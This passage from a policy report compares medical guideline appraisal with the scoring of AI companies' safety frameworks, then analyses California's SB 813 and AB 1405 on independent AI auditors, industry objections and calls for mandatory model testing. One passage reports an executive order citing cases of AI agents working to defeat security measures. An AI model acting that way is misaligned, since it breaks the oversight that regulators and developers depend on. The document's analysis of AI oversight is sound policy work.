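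Kredo, Gerritsen and colleagues (2012), in *Clinical practice guidelines within the Southern African development community*, compared how guidelines were developed with what they recommended. They found 30 guidelines from 13 countries and examined the advice on five conditions, including HIV, malaria and childhood diarrhea. Two reviewers scored the guidelines' methods with AGREE II. To judge the content, the researchers took a leading guideline for each condition and, with an expert, listed the recommendations that any current guideline should include. The HIV list had 25 points from WHO's 2010 guideline, such as when to start treatment and which drugs to use first. The researchers then calculated the percentage of the listed points that each national guideline contained.

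The guidelines did very badly on method, with median scores of 14% for rigor and 0% for editorial independence. Yet many gave good advice. Draft HIV guidelines from Zimbabwe and Lesotho contained more than 80% of the points on the list, although no HIV guideline scored above 30% for rigor. For childhood diarrhea, the guidelines of three countries reached 80% on content, but none scored above 20% for rigor.

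The likely explanation is that many countries had based their guidelines on WHO's without citing it. A recommendation copied from a good source is as sound as the original, but appraisers have to mark it down if they can't see the source. Kredo and colleagues found that a guideline's age mattered more clearly. Tanzania's 2005 HIV guideline still recommended an outdated drug as a first choice. An AI framework could similarly go out of date while keeping a high score for how it was written.

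The study could not show whether guidelines with high scores give better advice, because none scored above 44% for rigor. The researchers also did not calculate a correlation between the two sets of scores. A mismatch with the list was not always a fault. South Africa, for example, recommended an older malaria drug because its regulator had not yet registered the newer one.

Guidelines on chest scans for COVID-19 show a similar pattern. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared 44 recommendations with reference recommendations on the same questions. Eight matched in both direction and strength, and another 28 matched in direction only. So about four in five gave broadly the same advice as the reference, even though the guidelines' median score for editorial independence was 0%.

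Good presentation can also hide mistakes. *Can you trust clinical practice guidelines for laparoscopic surgery* describes a pilot study of four guidelines with 191 statements. The researchers regraded the statements using the supporting information supplied by the guidelines' authors. Their grades differed from the original ones for 38% to 74% of statements, depending on the guideline. An appraiser using AGREE II checks whether the evidence is clearly described but does not have to repeat the grading.

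A slower method is to trace each recommendation back to its source. *Current guidelines on the management of gestational diabetes mellitus* checked whether the search for evidence was consistent, the interpretation was reasonable and the recommendation followed from it. NICE's advice on target blood sugar levels did well at each step. Someone could do the same for an AI company's threshold if the company published enough of its reasoning.

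None of this evidence establishes that a high AGREE II score predicts sound advice, though it better supports the caution that a low score does not prove the advice is bad.

### Testing the scores on AI companies

The company that writes a safety framework also has to follow it, which is a further problem that clinical guidelines mostly avoid. Stelling and colleagues write that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A company could therefore score well for defining capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also reach 54%, three times the median, by copying the best passages from its rivals' frameworks, without changing its practices.

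The scores also don't measure whether a company keeps its word. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. A draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI left out of the final version. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

The Index grades both safety frameworks and results, so the two can be roughly compared. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no frameworks but got a C− for current harms, while Meta and xAI had published frameworks and got a D− and an F. Across all nine companies, the two sets of grades still tend to rise together, mainly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in both. But the current harms domain covers matters such as watermarks, privacy and military contracts, while the frameworks are mostly about catastrophes.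 The same small panel also graded both domains, and a reviewer who admires a company's framework may judge the rest of its record more kindly.

A proper test would compare graders' scores, fixed in advance, with what companies did afterwards. Counting broken promises would not work, because only a specific promise can clearly be broken. Anthropic set a deadline for its evaluations and missed it in 2024, but a company that had promised to run evaluations "as appropriate" could have taken another year without breaking its promise.

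The researchers should therefore check every company against the same list of practices, whatever its framework promises. They might record whether the company published test results on the day of release, whether outsiders tested the model beforehand, and how soon it reported a serious incident. The checkers should not know the scores. After a year, the researchers could see whether companies with higher scores had followed more of the practices.

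Testing whether the frameworks are sound would be harder, since AI has no reference guideline like WHO's. Researchers could measure how well the safeguards work by having the same team of professional attackers spend 100 hours on each company's best model, trying to get help with the same set of harmful tasks. If SaferAI's scores for risk treatment reflect how well safeguards work, the attackers should usually need longer to break the models of high-scoring companies. Researchers could also list every claim by a company that its model was below a capability threshold, and count how many of these claims later tests contradicted.

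The main obstacle is the small number of companies. With 12, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 before researchers can be reasonably confident that it is not due to chance. Large companies might also do better on everything because they can afford more safety staff and better writers.

Comparing commitments within each company would reduce both problems. SaferAI gives each company 65 scores, and a company may have a detailed policy on protecting model weights but a vague one on monitoring users. If companies usually did more in the areas where their frameworks scored well, company size could not explain the pattern. Regulators would then have a reason to inspect a company's lowest-scoring areas first. Without that pattern, a customer choosing between two AI companies would be wise to ignore their scores.

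## Independent auditors and California's verification laws

The people who score safety frameworks work mostly from what companies publish. Checking whether a company follows its framework requires reading its internal records, questioning its staff and testing its models. In September 2026, California enacted two laws that set rules for the AI auditors who would do this work, but neither law requires an AI developer to hire one.

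### Appraising a guideline and auditing a hospital

Medicine treats these as separate jobs. Appraisers use AGREE II to score how a panel wrote its guideline, and they need little more than the document. Clinical auditors check whether doctors follow the advice. They turn a recommendation into something they can count, review patients' records, report what they find, and check again later to see whether care has improved. Suppose a hospital treated 200 patients with severe COVID-19 and gave 150 of them the corticosteroids that the World Health Organization's panel strongly recommended. The auditors would report 75% adherence and then review the records of the other 50 patients, some of whom may have had a good reason to go without the drug.

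An audit of this kind doesn't assess whether the rule itself is sound. A clinic that followed Tanzania's 2005 HIV guideline perfectly would have scored 100% even though it was prescribing an outdated drug. Similarly, an auditor would have caught Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024, but only someone appraising the framework would have asked whether the longer interval the company then adopted was too long.

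Some of a framework's requirements are also hard to check. An auditor can easily confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report within six months and that the right officers approved it, but to judge whether the report makes a strong argument that a model is safe, the auditor has to assess the model. California's two laws roughly follow this division. Assembly Bill 1405 regulates audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, while Senate Bill 813 concerns organizations with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

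### What SB 813 does

Many summaries of SB 813 describe earlier versions of the bill. The first version would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by models that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By July 2026, the bill instead created a seven-member state commission to write two levels of safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its standards. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints the law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, but its summary still describes the commission.

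Under the final law, California's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 1, 2028 how an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO), which criteria it has to meet, and how it could lose that status. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. When writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses.

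An IVO may take money from that company at reasonable market rates, but it may not accept terms that make the payment or its size depend on what it finds. Each year it must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any changes in funding or governance that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but generally has to describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

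The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature.

The law states that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or help defend itself in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

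The August amendments also removed the standard IVOs would have used to judge a model. Under the July version, IVOs had to be able to verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. The final law calls for expertise in assessing risk but doesn't provide for anyone to set an acceptable level. Two IVOs could therefore agree about how dangerous a model was but disagree about whether its developer should release it.

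The deadline is also late given how quickly AI is advancing. The agency has until January 2028, nearly 16 months after the signing, to publish its criteria. At the rate METR reported, AI time horizons would grow about twentyfold in that time.

### What AB 1405 does

The companion bill became law on the same day, and its final text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). By January 1, 2029, the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors must list the standards they use and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, and auditors may not punish employees who do so.

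After each audit, the auditor must give the company a signed report with the results, the evidence for them, and ways to fix any problems. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. A guideline methodologist would want the same information before rating the evidence. However, the law does not require anyone to publish the report, and the public registry will include who the auditors are and how they work but not their findings.

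The independence rules bar auditors from taking on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, although their fee does not count as such a tie. Auditors also may not evaluate systems or controls that they helped design or run. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

The rule on future jobs became much weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. Earlier versions barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company until 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only "while participating in the audit", so an auditor could ask the company for a job as soon as their work on the audit ends.

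Legislators also narrowed the rule on past jobs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes how, in 2025, an Assembly committee had tightened the restrictions on moving between auditors and the companies they audit. An earlier version barred an audit if the company had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months, but the final law applies that limit only to people who had a material role in whatever the audit covers. This change is easier to defend, because someone who used to work on a company's advertising may have no stake in its tests for biological weapons.

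There is also a case for loosening the rule on future jobs. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and some might refuse to become auditors if they then couldn't work for the main employers in their field for a year. But those employers can offer very high pay, so an auditor hoping for a job has a strong reason not to offend them. The legislature could have kept a shorter waiting period, or made auditors disclose when they first discussed a job.

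### How the laws compare with medicine's rules

Medicine's conflict-of-interest rules mainly cover people who write guidelines, while California's cover people who examine companies. Both are meant to keep people from deciding questions in which they have an interest, and the table compares them on that basis.

| Issue | Medicine | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring interests | Panel members declare financial interests and often intellectual ones | IVOs report relevant changes in funding and governance each year | The registry does not list auditors' interests |
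| Payment by the company under review | Most guideline organizations refuse direct industry funding | Allowed at market rates if it does not depend on the result | Reasonable pay for the audit is allowed |
| Other financial ties | Members sell investments or stay out of the decision | The agency considers how an IVO manages them | No audit if a tie would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
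| Past work for the company | NICE counts payments from the previous 12 months | No fixed period | 12 months, for people materially involved in the subject |
| Future work for the company | The Institute of Medicine has members declare planned activities | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit |
| Judging one's own work | The chest physicians barred members from voting on it | No specific rule | Prohibited |
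| Attachment to an opinion | Some organizations treat it as a conflict | No specific rule | A general duty to be impartial |
| Breaking the rules | Only 15 of 60 organizations surveyed had a procedure | The agency can suspend or end an IVO's designation | Removal from the registry and possible referral to the Attorney General |

California's rules are stronger than those of most medical organizations on enforcement, at least as written, but weaker on financial conflicts of interest. The ban on linking pay to results would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer could still choose a more lenient IVO next time. A small IVO with one large customer would know this without being told.

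The obvious way to fund an audit is to charge the company being audited. The Assembly committee describes a June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic that included government money or a pooled fund as alternatives, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. A fund like this would help most if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

The working groups in SB 813 are the closest equivalent in either law to a guideline panel. Engineers from competing companies would contribute knowledge that only they have, and the agency would make the final decision. This resembles the World Health Organization's practice of letting experts present evidence without deciding the recommendation. But the law doesn't limit the share of industry members or require a methodologist, members of the public or a declaration of interests. Two of the seven members of the abandoned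 commission (29%) would have come from AI businesses, which is within the 25–30% limit that the Institute of Medicine suggested in 2009 for panelists with conflicts of interest.

The agency could add the missing safeguards without a new law. It could publish each working group member's interests, cap the share of members who come from developers, and appoint a methodologist to each group. It could also require IVOs to rate the certainty of every major finding and explain the rating. These are this report's suggestions, and SB 813 does not mention GRADE or guideline methods.

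### What the industry objected to

The Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the August amendments but still opposed SB 813. It argued that California did not generally require private companies to have AI audits, so the state should decide where audits were necessary before creating a system for approving auditors.

Other trade groups had argued almost the reverse when they opposed AB 1405. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two allied groups called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors had no common procedures or professional rules. BSA (2025) also opposed the bill, partly because it considered AI auditing immature.

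Each objection is reasonable alone, but if the state cannot require audits until there are qualified auditors, and cannot decide who is qualified until it requires audits, it will do neither. The history of California's bills fits this pattern. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and several bills on chatbots and automated decisions contained similar requirements. The Assembly committee reported that none of these requirements had become law as of July 2026.

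BSA's complaint about competence is stronger. SB 813 does not require an IVO to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation, or independently validated methods. The state could therefore give the same title to organizations of very different quality, and customers and courts might trust them equally. The agency can fix this when it writes the criteria, but the statute does not require it to.

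BSA also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice, because a company without one might look careless in court. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish fault. The final text protects companies from liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, but does not address how courts should treat a company's decision to skip an audit. This uncertainty may become the law's main source of pressure on developers.

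TechNet warned of a patchwork of state schemes, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own. BSA preferred international standards for the same reason. Common standards would save companies work, but few have adopted the existing AI standards.

The Chamber of Commerce objected to the July version for a different reason, arguing that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other use of AI. The committee suggested adding staff or using working groups to draft the standards. The legislature kept working groups but removed the commission, so no body is now responsible for turning the groups' advice into safety standards.

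### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach, first outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and described in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. California began with little compulsion because companies have much of the technical expertise. The state trusts them to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims about risks and safeguards.

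Singer and colleagues see this as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because what companies disclose can guide later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the report describes SB 53 as only a first step and recommends that California improve its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

This is a good argument for disclosure, but it depends heavily on verification, because a company can disclose a great deal of evidence that nobody outside can check. SB 813 will give California a list of organizations qualified to check it, but a developer with something to hide can decline to hire them. The companies that volunteer will probably be the ones most confident of doing well, so even a series of good audits would reveal little about the rest.

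The Carnegie report's list of contributors illustrates how small this field is. One member of its writing group has since moved to Anthropic, and one member of its advisory group to OpenAI. Carnegie discloses both moves and says they did the work before changing jobs. Under medical rules, they would also have to disclose when they began planning to move.

Illinois went further in 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, a bill that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly committee, the auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, and must report any material departures from the law and any conflicts of interest among its own staff. The developer must publish a summary, and state officials can see the full report. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. It would deal with two of the main gaps in California's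 laws, although the developer would still hire its own auditor.

### Calls for mandatory testing

Some leading companies now ask for more than audits. In 2024 Anthropic thought that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that it was not yet clear what the tests should be. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks.

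Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that developers test their own models, independent organizations assess them, and the government test them for the most consequential risks. Government testing before release would be mandatory for the most advanced models. Microsoft wants the government involved because these models may have unfamiliar abilities, and officials have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants a federal law and considers voluntary disclosure requirements insufficient, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

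*Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists the plan's five steps for Congress, which go beyond testing to include legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and a duty for cloud companies to know who is using AI models. Microsoft belongs to BSA, the trade group that called SB 813 premature less than four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since BSA objected mainly to a separate state scheme for private auditors, but Microsoft's plan makes it harder to accept that the whole field is too immature for outside checks.

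Government testers would not depend on a developer for their fees, which would remove the largest conflict of interest in California's scheme, but they could have other conflicts. A government might want its own country's companies to win, or be a major customer of the model under test, and its staff could leave for the same high-paying employers. Microsoft also wants governments to keep authority over the requirements while building on practices that the industry has already developed. A government short of expertise could adopt the industry's tests with little scrutiny, so it would need conflict-of-interest rules for the people who choose the tests.

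California's government has moved in the same direction. On September 18, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and cases of AI agents working to defeat security measures. It directed state agencies to speed up work on both new laws and convened experts to recommend stronger ones.

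The resulting report came out on November 18. It recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems to design their successors. In effect, the recommendations would restore the state-set standards that legislators removed in August and make them mandatory.

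The expert advisers included Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer and early product leader at Google and Twitter, and three professors: Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The governor's office describes none of the four as working for a frontier developer, which would be the most obvious conflict of interest. But a guideline panel writing the baseline standards would also need more technical specialists and a methodologist.

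The recommendations are not yet binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in early December Newsom was planning another executive order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster. If the legislature makes verification mandatory in 2027 without changing SB 813's deadline, the law could require developers to hire independent verifiers before the state has decided who qualifies.
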